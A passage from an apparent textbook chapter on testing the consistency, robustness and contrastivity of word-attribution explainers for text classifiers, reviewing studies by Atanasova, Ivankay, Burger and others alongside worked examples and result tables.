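To compare explainers, researchers usually want one figure for a whole dataset, which they get by averaging over many ordinary pairs of texts rather than searching for the worst pair. The most thorough test of this kind is dataset consistency, from *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020). Its principle is that if a network processes two texts similarly, their attributions should be similar too. A network can reach the same prediction for two texts through different processing, so the test compares activations, the numbers that the network's units produce while it processes a text.

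### Comparing activations with attributions

For each network and explainer, Atanasova and colleagues first chose pairs of texts. Their largest test set has 9,824 examples and therefore about 48 million possible pairs, too many to explain, so they took the 2,000 pairs with the greatest word overlap and sampled 2,000 more from the rest to cover both similar and dissimilar texts.

For each pair $x_i$ and $x_j$, they took the absolute difference between the network's activations on the two texts, and then the absolute difference between the two attributions. This gave two lists of distances, and the result of the test is Spearman's rank correlation between them:

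$$\rho\big(\,D(M(x_i), M(x_j)),\; D(\omega_{x_i, y_i}, \omega_{x_j, y_i})\,\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ stands for the activations on $x$, and $\omega_{x,c}$ for the attribution of $x$ with target class $c$. Both attributions have the same target class, the correct class $y_i$ of the first text, so they can't differ merely because they explain different classes. The correlation is 1 if ranking the pairs by the distance between their activations gives the same order as ranking them by the distance between their attributions. Honegger's stability axiom for numerical predictions works similarly, but uses distances between inputs instead of distances between activations.

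The study used three datasets. In e-SNLI, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The reviews in Movie Reviews average 835 tokens, and the tweets in Tweet Sentiment Extraction average about 20. Atanasova and colleagues trained five copies each of three types of network, starting from different random seeds. The convolutional network (CNN) detects patterns in short runs of words, the LSTM reads a text one word at a time, and BERT is a larger pretrained transformer.

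They tested three methods that alter the input (LIME, occlusion and Shapley value sampling) and three gradient methods. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with zeros and records the change in output. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values from a limited number of random word orders. The gradient methods were the plain gradient, input-times-gradient, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU. All three return a number for each coordinate of a word's vector. To combine these numbers, they averaged them or took their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The L2 norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counted for or against a class. They used random scores as a baseline.

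The table gives the correlations for five of the ten sets of scores.

| Network and dataset | Random | LIME | Occlusion | Shapley sampling | Input-times-gradient, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| BERT, Movie Reviews | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
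| CNN, Movie Reviews | 0.12 | 0.40 | −0.36 | −0.43 | 0.43 |
| CNN, tweets | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| LSTM, Movie Reviews | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.18 |
| LSTM, tweets | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Atanasova and colleagues describe the correlations as low to moderate, and no explainer exceeded 0.43. They report the clearest correlations for LIME and the gradient methods, but the ranking depends heavily on the network. On Movie Reviews, occlusion scored −0.36 with the CNN and 0.43 with the LSTM, while input-times-gradient scored 0.43 with the CNN and −0.18 with the LSTM. A negative correlation means that attributions tended to be less alike when activations were more alike. It's hard to see why an explainer would be right about one network and systematically backwards about another, so something else is probably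 affecting the figures.

Text length might explain why the random baseline reached 0.13 for BERT on Movie Reviews, higher than every explainer except LIME. The paper does not specify how it subtracts the attributions of two texts with different numbers of words. If the program pads the shorter list with zeros and the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, two 20-word texts would differ by 1/3 per position on average. A 10-word text and a 20-word text would differ by 1/3 in the first ten positions and by 1/2 in the other ten, or about 0.42 overall. If activations also differ more between texts of unequal length, the differences in random scores will correlate with the differences in activations.

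The Movie Reviews figures are also less certain than they would be with 4,000 independent pairs. The test set has only 199 reviews, so each appears in about 40 pairs, and a few unusual reviews can shift the result. The LSTM had barely learned the task, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the classes) of 0.57, compared with 0.86 for BERT.

Even with perfect alignment, activation distance would only be a proxy for a difference in reasoning. A network's units can encode a review's subject, length or style without affecting the predicted class. A positive and a negative review of the same film could have similar activations in most units and differ in the few that determine the class. Correct attributions would then differ sharply, and the test would penalise the explainer for this. It would also penalise integrated gradients on the earlier model that takes the larger of two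 cues.

### One text and several networks

Atanasova and colleagues used the same method to test cross-model consistency, which they call rationale consistency. They kept the text fixed and compared pairs of networks with the same architecture. Some pairs were trained from different seeds and were expected to process the text similarly. Other pairs used networks with random, untrained weights and were expected to process it differently. An explainer does well if its attributions differ more when the two networks' activations differ more.

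These correlations were higher. On e-SNLI, the best explainer reached 0.82 for the CNN, 0.70 for the LSTM and 0.52 for BERT. LIME was the best for both the LSTM and BERT, but no explainer was best everywhere. The higher correlations may be partly due to the untrained networks, because an explainer could get a high correlation just by treating trained and untrained networks differently, which would be much easier than detecting differences in reasoning between two trained networks.

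The random baseline's correlation was close to zero in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset, but it was 0.43 for the CNN on Movie Reviews, higher than for two of the real explainers, which is again a reason for caution. Review length may explain the high value, because the correlation pools comparisons from reviews of very different lengths, and length could affect both distances. Alignment can't be the cause, because each comparison involves a single text.

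Activations are also hard to compare between networks because their hidden units may not correspond. Suppose two hidden units have activations of 3 and 1 in one network, and another network has the same two units in the opposite order, with its connections rearranged to match. The networks compute the same thing, but comparing them unit by unit gives a difference of 2 in each position. This problem matters most for networks trained from scratch. Copies of BERT start from the same pretrained weights, so their units are more likely to correspond.

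Variation between seeds matters because a developer usually publishes only one of the networks that training could have produced. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, 2025) discusses language models that are equally accurate and differ only in their training seed, but whose word scores are sensitive to that seed. Equally accurate models may have learned different rules, so some of the variation in scores may correctly reflect differences between the models.

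### Gaps between classes and the model's confidence

A third test in the study, confidence indication, concerns contrastivity more than consistency. The more confident a model is, the larger the gap should be between the words' scores for the predicted class and their scores for the other classes. Atanasova and colleagues computed this gap for each word and added up the gaps. With more than two classes, they used the largest, smallest and average gaps. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the model's confidence from these numbers and measured its average error.

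In the bag-of-words example, the gaps between positive and negative are 3.0 for "superb", −0.5 for "but" and −2.3 for "drags", which add up to 0.2. If those were the only two classes, the softmax would turn this sum into a 55% probability for positive. So exact attributions perfectly predict the confidence of a linear two-class model.

BERT was so often confident that the regression could do well by always predicting the average. To prevent this, Atanasova and colleagues repeated the training examples with lower model confidence until every level of confidence was equally common. On e-SNLI with BERT, the average error was then 0.16 for Shapley sampling and between 0.24 and 0.27 for the gradient methods. The researchers had expected the methods that alter the input to do well, since these methods compute their scores from changes in the model's confidence.

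For the CNN, removing the sign from input-times-gradient attributions made them more consistent but less informative about the classes. With the rebalanced data, averaging the coordinates, which keeps the sign, gave errors of 0.15 on e-SNLI and 0.07 on Movie Reviews, compared with 0.23 and 0.16 for the L2 norm, which removes it. But the L2 norm did better on dataset consistency, with 0.40 against 0.17 on e-SNLI and 0.43 against 0.32 on Movie Reviews.

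An explainer can pass the confidence test even if its scores for individual words are uninformative. For example, one that divided each class's score equally among all the words would have the correct total gap and would perfectly predict a two-class model's confidence, but it would not show which words are important.

*Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021) turned both ideas into training objectives. One rewards a model for selecting similar explanations for similar instances, and the other rewards it for explanation scores that match its confidence in the prediction. The second objective brought the scores and the confidence closer together, most of all on the movie reviews. But after such training, a good result on the same tests is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are faithful.

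### Averaging over texts with the same label

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, dispense with activations and treat two texts as similar if they have the same label. Their Explanation Stability Score (ESS) is the mean cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of two such texts, over $N$ pairs:

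$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(S(x_1^{(i)}),\, S(x_2^{(i)})\big)$$

They computed it for BERT, RoBERTa (a model with a similar design) and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). The texts came from SST-2, which has short passages from film reviews, and IMDB, which has full reviews. They also paraphrased the texts by giving each word a 20% chance of being replaced with a WordNet synonym. The table shows the results on the test data.

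| Model | SST-2, original | SST-2, paraphrased | IMDB, original | IMDB, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| RoBERTa | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.189 | 0.170 |
| DistilBERT | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Sakib and colleagues take a score close to 0 as a sign that a model's reasoning is unstable. But the objection to Honegger's clusters applies here too, because two reviews can be positive for different reasons, so a low average may be correct. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that a shared label is weak evidence of shared reasoning. In a two-class task, even completely random reasoning gives the same prediction half the time.

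The scores also can't be interpreted without a rule for lining up different texts. The paper doesn't give one, and the two obvious choices can give opposite results. Suppose that in the bag-of-words model "hilarious" has a weight of 1.8 for positive, and "script", like "acting", has a weight of zero. The attributions below are exact, with zeros added to the end of the shorter list.

| Pair of texts | Cosine, matched by position | Cosine, matched by word |
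|---|---|---|
| "superb acting" and "the acting is superb" | 0 | 1 |
| "superb acting" and "hilarious script" | 1 | 0 |

Matching explanations by word position gives higher consistency scores to texts whose important words happen to come in the same place, while matching them by word mostly measures how much vocabulary the texts share.

A comparison with pairs that have different labels would help. If the explanations of positive and negative reviews for the same target class also had a similarity of 0.11, we could learn nothing about a class from a score of 0.11 within it. Sakib and colleagues report neither this comparison nor a random baseline. A high score would not be enough either, because a method that gave every text the same explanation would score a perfect 1.

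The paraphrase results need similar care. For BERT on SST-2, the average fell from 0.110 to 0.095, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.021) that the paper presents as evidence that explanations are sensitive to small changes. But the procedure compares the paraphrased texts only with one another, not with their originals, so every explanation could change completely without changing the average. The average could also fall simply because synonyms vary more than the common words they replace, leaving the texts with fewer words in common. The natural measure would be the similarity between each text's explanation and its paraphrase's explanation.

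The paper also concludes that DistilBERT's explanations are more robust to paraphrasing. DistilBERT's scores fell by less in absolute terms, but they were nearly zero to begin with. In relative terms, they fell by 15% on IMDB test reviews, compared with 10% for BERT and RoBERTa.

Noise in SHAP may have lowered all the scores. The study allowed 100 model evaluations per text, too few to score several hundred tokens with any precision, and Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that the ESS inherits the explainer's noise. The fidelity results are another reason for doubt. The paper defines fidelity in two ways, one of which is the average drop in the model's confidence after the five words with the largest SHAP scores are masked. For RoBERTa this drop was at most 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point, so either the SHAP scores missed the words that mattered or there is a problem with the calculation.

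### Paraphrases written as matched pairs

A more direct test compares each text with a rewritten version of itself. *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (Wang, Shen and colleagues at Baidu, 2022) provides such pairs for sentiment analysis, sentence similarity and reading comprehension, in English and Chinese. The English sentiment data has 1,999 pairs. In one, "fresh dialogue, energetic music" becomes "novel dialogue, vigorous music". For each task, two annotators wrote the variants and two others checked them.

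The consistency measure compares the ranked list of important words in the new text with the list for the original. If $O_i$ and $P_i$ are the top $i$ words of the original and the rewritten text, and $n$ is the length of the list, it is

$$\mathrm{MAP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|P_i \cap O_i|}{i}$$

This is the overlap averaged across all depths, usually reported as a percentage. The alignment problem affects it too. In the worked example, replacing "superb" with "excellent" gives overlaps of 0, 1/2 and 2/3, so the score is 39% instead of 100%.

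The annotators changed the text in three ways, by altering dispensable words, replacing important words with synonyms or related words, and rearranging the syntax. Wang and colleagues expect the explanation to change when an important word is replaced, as when "I hate you" becomes "I dislike you", but to stay the same after the other two kinds of edit. The overlap score counts any change in the explanation as a failure, so averaging it over all three kinds of edit penalises some expected changes. Scoring each kind of edit separately would avoid this.

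The results below for English sentiment cover both consistency and faithfulness. The faithfulness test measures how much the model's probability drops when roughly the most important fifth of the words are removed. Wang and colleagues tested integrated gradients (IG), attention weights and LIME.

| Network | Consistency: IG | Attention | LIME | Drop in probability: IG | Attention | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
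| LSTM | 67.2 | 67.8 | 63.2 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa-base | 64.1 | 69.2 | 61.0 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa-large | 40.6 | 75.9 | 62.9 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

Attention was the most consistent method for every network, by the widest margin for RoBERTa-large. But removing its top-ranked words had the least effect on the prediction, and the effect shrank as its consistency rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that the removal test is inaccurate for attention. A simpler explanation is that attention gives high weights to much the same words whether or not those words decide the class. Attention was also among the most consistent methods in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025), which adapts the tests of Atanasova and colleagues.

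All such pairs depend on a human judgement that the model should reason about both texts in the same way. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) states that its criteria come from people's basic intuition. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) checked that intuition by having five graduate students examine 100 one-word edits, such as "role" to "character", and judge whether the prediction or the highlighted words ought to change. Their answers describe what a sensible reader would do, but a neural network may treat "role" and "character" differently.

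Newer tests apply similar changes to the prompts of generative language models. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) duplicates, paraphrases or reorders parts of a prompt, and measures the rank correlation and the overlap of the top five items. Attention and perturbation methods had high rank stability, but they split the importance of duplicated material between the copies. The paper treats this as a fault and proposes a method, RISE, to suppress it. Whether it is a fault depends on what the explanation is meant to show. Shapley values must give equal credit to two copies that play the same role, but a user who wants to know which information mattered may prefer to see it once.

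### Translations as similar inputs

Translations serve as ready-made paraphrases. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, gave multilingual classifiers the same sentence pairs in English and in Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French. The classifiers again had to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. Both versions are natural text, whereas sentences with words deleted can confuse a model simply because they look strange.

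To handle alignment explicitly, they also used a separate program to match the words of each translation to the English words, then added together the scores of all the words matched to the same English word. For example, the German words "20" and "Uhr" both correspond to "8pm", so the sum of their scores is compared with the score of "8pm". They report the average Spearman correlation between the English scores and the aligned foreign ones. The table gives some of the results for the model's top prediction.

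| Explainer | Signed scores | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Layer activation | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.23 | – |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | – |
| LIME | 0.04 | – |

How the coordinates were combined mattered more than which gradient method was used. Input-times-gradient was the most consistent explainer with the L2 norm, but among the least consistent when the sign was kept. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that the L2 version is the most faithful. But the L2 norm measures only how strongly a word affects the output, so the scores can match across the two languages even if the word supports a different class in each.

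This concern is more pressing because layer activation, which cannot distinguish one class from another, came second in a test meant to measure faithfulness. The method scores a word by the size of the word's activations in one layer and does not use the model's output, so its figures were identical whether Zaman and Belinkov explained the top prediction or the model's loss, a measure of its error.

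Some of the inconsistency probably came from the classifiers. When Zaman and Belinkov added Thai, Swahili and Urdu, the languages on which the models performed worst, they found a strong correlation (0.83, over seven languages) between a model's accuracy in a language and the consistency of its explanations there. When a model misinterprets the Swahili version of a sentence, it bases its answer on something different, so a faithful explanation should differ too.

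## Searching for the small change that moves an explanation most

The average similarity between explanations for ordinary pairs of texts can be high even when a few near-identical texts get completely different explanations. For example, a 20-word review with 15 possible substitutes for each word has 300 variants with one word changed. If 299 of their explanations have a similarity of 0.98 to the original explanation and one has a similarity of zero, the average is still 0.977. With three words changed, there are almost four million variants, and a random sample would probably miss the few whose explanations change sharply.

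Rare failures matter because someone who wants to mislead a doctor or a content moderator can choose wording that triggers them. A user who sees a single explanation also can't tell whether it is misleading. Worst-case tests therefore look for a text that means nearly the same as the original and gets the same prediction, but whose explanation is as different as possible.

### Change in the explanation per change in the text

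Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, adapted the Lipschitz ratio to text. For a classifier $F$, a text $s$ and a target class $l$, they define

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s} \in N(s)} \frac{d\big[A(\tilde{s}, F, l),\; A(s, F, l)\big]}{d_s(\tilde{s}, s)}$$

where $A$ is the attribution and $N(s)$ is a set of nearby texts. Only texts with the same predicted class as $s$ count. The attribution distance $d$ is $(1 - r)/2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, so it runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for exact opposites. The text distance $d_s$ comes from the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings in the same way.

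In one example, a classifier of film reviews labels "press the delete key" negative. Changing "press" to "hit" doesn't change the label, but the correlation between the attributions for the two versions falls to −0.05. This gives an attribution distance of 0.525 and a text distance just under 0.02, so the ratio of the two is 30. An older search changed "press" to "newspaper", which makes the sentence nonsensical, and produced a correlation of 0.6 and a ratio of only 1.1.

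Dividing the change in the explanation by the text distance matters most when two edits change the explanation equally. Ivankay and colleagues give two rewritings of a news item about Intel. In one, the company launches "a specification that added support" for a type of wi-fi, and in the other it inserts "a dies that summing support". The correlations with the original attribution are 0.27 and 0.28, so the two edits would seem equally serious if only the explanations were compared. The ratios are 20 and 4, because the second text is much further from the original. This difference is useful because an explainer that breaks down only on garbled text is less worrying than one that breaks down on normal English.

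Errors in the sentence embeddings affect the ratio, especially when the distance between texts is small. If the embedding model rates two texts as 0.99 similar instead of 0.98, the ratio doubles. Ivankay and colleagues therefore also report the ratio with a second embedding model, and with perplexity (how surprising a language model finds the text) in the denominator. To score an explainer overall, they take the worst case over rewordings of each text, $k(s)$, and average it over a dataset.

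Nobody can check every nearby text, so a program tries replacing words with others that fit the context and keeps the replacements that change the attribution most without changing the predicted class. The largest ratio of attribution change to text distance that it finds is only a lower limit on the true maximum, and a better search might find a higher one. For most of the networks, explainers and datasets tested, the new search found ratios 30% to 50% higher than the older search did when text distance was measured with embeddings, and 50% to 150% higher when it was measured with perplexity.

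### How far attributions can move

The older search comes from Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights on news, film reviews, business reviews and fake news, using six kinds of network. For every network and explainer, the search lowered the correlation between attributions much more than replacing random words with random synonyms did. No kind of network protected the gradient methods noticeably better than the others. Attention weights in transformers were more stable, though less so in BERT's later layers. This is only a weak reason to prefer attention as an explanation, because it can be stable and still have little to do with the prediction.

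That study did not divide the change in explanation by the distance between the texts. It also let the search replace up to 40% of the words, which is hardly a small change, even though sentence similarity mostly stayed above 0.7.

In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) compared kinds of edit on 872 sentences from film reviews, using integrated gradients to explain a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. An edit succeeded if it changed the explanation substantially without changing the prediction.

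| Kind of edit | Words changed, on average | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Different form of the same word | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion of the least important words | 3.0 | 32.1% |

After misspellings, about 770 of the 872 explanations had a cosine similarity below 0.6 to the original. Deleting the least important word succeeded for only 7% of sentences. This is mildly encouraging for integrated gradients, because removing a truly unimportant word should not change the other words' scores.

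The large effect of misspellings does not necessarily show a fault in the explainer, because the edits targeted the word with the highest score, and a correct explanation should often change when that word becomes unreadable. Suppose the bag-of-words model from the worked example also gives "charming" a weight of 1.4 for positive and zero for the other classes. In "superb and charming", misspelling "superb" as "suberb" removes its weight, but the review stays positive because of "charming". The exact attributions go from (2.0, 1.4) to (0, 1.4), with a cosine similarity of 0.57, so a perfect explainer would fail at a threshold of 0.6. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that the scores move to other words when the most important one is misspelled.

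Newer work also reports large changes outside text. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) applied an existing attack to LIME on security data. Every predicted label stayed the same, but the similarity between the old and new explanations fell to 0.131.

### LIME's own instability

Some of the change in a LIME explanation comes from LIME's random word deletions and would occur without any edit to the text. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this before searching for edits. In their software, LIME makes 5,000 copies of the text with words deleted by default. They varied the number from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the default one. The mean similarity was 82.0% for tweets, 84.0% for descriptions of medical symptoms and 71.5% for film reviews.

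Explanations of long texts are less stable because LIME has to estimate a coefficient for every distinct word. An 11-word tweet needs few copies, and its explanations were quite stable with far fewer than the default number. For the reviews, which average 230 words, using fewer than about 4,000 copies meant that small changes in the number gave very different explanations. Burger and colleagues argue that earlier work, which used only 500 copies, greatly overestimated how much edits destabilise LIME.

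They then searched for edits that would damage the explanation, changing up to a tenth of the words or three words, whichever was more. They left the most important words unchanged, since replacing those would naturally change the explanation. The table shows how many of the original top words were still at the top after the edits, with BERT as the classifier.

| Texts | Top words compared | Text unchanged | Random edits | Search |
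|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 2 | 87% | 75% | 71% |
| Symptom descriptions | 3 | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 80% | 72% |

The search made the explanations less stable, but the first column shows that some of the loss occurs without any edit. For film reviews, LIME lost 17% of the top words with no edit and 28% after the search. For tweets, random edits caused most of the loss, which is unsurprising when three changes can affect over a quarter of the words.

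Even this comparison may overstate the search's success, because a program that tries many edits and keeps the worst result also selects for random noise. Suppose repeated LIME runs on one unchanged text have an average similarity of 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A search that tried 300 edits with no real effect on the explanation and kept the lowest similarity would then report about 0.69. Explaining the chosen text again, with fresh random deletions, would remove most of this bias. Repeatable explainers such as integrated gradients and attention don't have this problem.

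Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, tested how few words a search needs to change to alter an explanation. They used 20 texts from each of the two shorter datasets. Changing one word sometimes halved the similarity, measured by rank-biased overlap at $p = 0.5$. For instance, changing "feeling really sick" to "feeling truly sick" lowered the similarity to 49.1%. A more thorough search raised the success rate on symptom descriptions from 22% to 50%, but took about three and a half times as long.

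Many apparent failures disappear if the measure gives credit for synonyms. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) matched each replaced word with its replacement and counted them as partly the same. On symptom descriptions, at a threshold of 50% similarity, this reduced the success rate under the Jaccard measure from 98% to 8%, so most of the Jaccard failures came from the alignment problem. Under rank-biased overlap with $p = 0.5$, the success rate stayed at 24%. But the correction may give too much credit, because it relies on ordinary word vectors, which often place words with opposite meanings close together.

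### What a failure shows

A failed test could mean that the explainer is at fault, that the model's reasoning changed, or that the two texts were never equivalent. Many published examples are of the last kind. Burger and Walter's older search moved a patient's rash from the knees to the hips. The change satisfied every automatic constraint, but a doctor would not consider the two descriptions equivalent. In the earlier study by Ivankay and colleagues, a headline about the American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld became one about Clinton. Their program's most common substitutions include "tar" for "oil" in news stories and "cinematographic" for "movie" in reviews.

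Similarity models trained on specialised text can still miss a change in meaning. *DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) used one trained on medical text. It gave a similarity of 0.93 to two drug reviews, although one reported "sexual dysfunction" and the other "nerve dysfunction", which are different side effects. People should therefore read the worst cases before counting them as failures. This is manageable because a search returns only one text for each original.

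A model may respond differently to equivalent texts even when it predicts the same class for both. In the Intel example, both rewritings raised the probability of the science and technology class from 0.78 to 0.95, so the model's response had changed.

A more direct check is to test what the new explanation implies. Burger and Walter describe a tweet about dogs and tennis in which the search changed "play tennis" to "toy tennis". This raised LIME's score for "tennis" from 0.04 to 3.04, making it the most important word. If the new score is right, deleting "tennis" should affect the prediction far more in the edited tweet than in the original. If deleting it has about the same effect in both, the error is in LIME. The edit is bad English, but the check would still separate a change in the model from an error in the explainer.

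Without such a check, the cause of a change in an explanation is open to interpretation. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* reports that, after paraphrasing, its method's rankings correlated at 0.69 with the originals. It attributes the shift to real changes in which parts of the prompt the model depends on. That may be right, but a noisy method could also produce a correlation of 0.69.

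In a ReLU network, a gradient explanation can change while the output barely moves. The network is made of linear pieces, and where two pieces meet, the output is continuous but the gradient can jump. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises constructions that use this to change gradient attributions by arbitrarily large amounts while keeping the prediction nearly the same. The gradient is then correct at the exact point where it was taken, but it poorly describes how the model behaves nearby, which is what most users want to know. These constructions rely on tiny continuous changes, whereas replacing a word moves the input a long way, so they only partly explain the failures on text.

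Two explanations can also differ without either being wrong. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted LIME-style linear models to a classifier of census records, using several ways of sampling nearby records. Drawing a second sample in the same way changed the top feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling the sampled columns to break their correlations changed it in 16% to 20%. Yet all the linear models predicted the classifier's output on real nearby records about equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.0064 to 0.0066. When several straight-line approximations fit a curved function equally well, the data provide no basis for choosing one list of scores over another.

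LIME's own sampling method did worse. It changed the top feature in 90% of cases and had an error of 0.0172, so the different explanations were also less accurate. Burger cautions that this method differed from the other procedures in several respects at once, which makes it hard to say what caused the difference in results.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to reduce random noise is to take more samples, though this doesn't reduce errors that every run shares. The error in an average typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving LIME's noise takes about four times as many runs of the classifier. The extra computation adds up quickly in a worst-case test, which needs a new explanation for every edit it tries. The 2023 search by Burger and colleagues took three to nine minutes for each tweet or symptom description, depending on the classifier. In 2025,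 Burger and colleagues estimated 125 days of continuous computation on one graphics processor for their full comparison of measures on film reviews.

LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original text, so if random deletion produces few of them, the explanation depends on a handful of copies. *GLIME* (2023) changes the sampling and reaches comparable stability with fewer samples, and its linear models also fit the classifier better. In the same experiments, LIME became more stable when it gave all copies equal weight, but the explanation then describes a wider region and may be less accurate for the text in question. Burger's 2026 paper gives an example from simulated data, where the squared error was 0.109 close to the input but 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, because only 4.3% of the samples fell close to the input.

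Another option is to replace words instead of deleting them, so that the classifier doesn't get broken sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model fill the gaps with fluent text, and reports more stable and faithful explanations than LIME's. This requires extra calls to a language model. It also changes what a score means, because the effect of removing "superb" now depends on what the language model puts in its place.

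SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which smooths out the abrupt gradient changes in a ReLU network. This multiplies the computation by the number of copies, and it can hide a real change in which cues the model uses.

A developer can also change the classifier instead of the explainer. In *DARE*, Ivankay and colleagues penalized changes in integrated-gradients attributions while training classifiers. They compared this with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which uses texts edited to cause classification errors. The table gives the results for integrated gradients after a worst-case search. A lower ratio means a more stable explanation.

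| Texts and training | Similarity of attributions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer research abstracts, ordinary | 0.06 | 2.2 |
| Cancer research abstracts, adversarial | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| Cancer research abstracts, attribution penalty | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Drug reviews, ordinary | 0.48 | 3.3 |
| Drug reviews, adversarial | 0.49 | 2.8 |
| Drug reviews, attribution penalty | 0.86 | 0.8 |

Ivankay and colleagues report that the ratio fell by 40% to 60%, although their figures for four explainers range from 38% to 76%. The penalty used only integrated gradients, but plain gradients, attention weights and DeepLIFT (which compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input) also became more stable. This makes it less likely that the classifiers had only learned to keep one explainer's scores steady.

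The penalty may not have made the explanations more faithful, because it discourages any change in the attribution, including changes that correctly follow the model's reasoning. The same kind of search also produced both the training and test texts, and Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might still find small edits that change the explanations. Training took a lot of computation, running on four high-end graphics processors. The study has no results with the penalty for its longest texts, hospital discharge summaries averaging 2,500 words.

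Some instability may be impossible to remove without giving up something else. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking can be faithful, stable across equally good models and complete (ordering every pair of features) all at once. Words often overlap, as "very" and "good" do in "very good". In a small experiment with five DistilBERT classifiers that differed only in their random seed, an attention-based ranking gave an unstable order for 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs. The paper calls this preliminary evidence because the theorem does not formally cover attention. Reporting such words as tied would make the ranking more stable but wouldn't show which one a particular model relied on.

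## What makes an explanation contrastive

The consistency tests compare explanations of different texts, and an explainer can pass them without showing why the model chose one class rather than another. A contrastive explanation shows this by answering a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?" In the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, P is the fact and Q is the foil.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A local farmer explains it by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not keeping enough food in reserve. They needn't disagree about the causes. The farmer wants to know why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official wants to know why it struck India rather than other countries that also had a drought.

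### A cause without a counterpart

Lipton's rule, first published in 1990, is that an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding cause in the history of Q. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis.

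The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a weaker rule, that the answer must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. In his example, he went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton objects that Monash's invitation would pass this test even if Oxford had also invited Lewis, but the invitation couldn't then explain his choice.

Lipton did not define a "corresponding" cause or say what to do when several differences have opposing effects. His rule also works best when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two patients. It is harder to use to explain why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, because there is only one thermometer. A classifier's decision about a single review presents the same difficulty. But the classifier scores every class for the same text, so we can compare each word's effect on the fact's score with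 its effect on the foil's score.

### How the foil changes the answer

The confidence test of Atanasova and colleagues used the gap between a word's scores for two classes. That gap is also a contrastive attribution, because it measures how much the word adds to the fact's lead over the foil. In the bag-of-words example, the gaps change when the foil changes.

| Question | superb | but | drags | Total |
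|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why positive? | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| Why positive rather than negative? | 3.0 | −0.5 | −2.3 | 0.2 |
| Why positive rather than neutral? | 1.9 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.6 |

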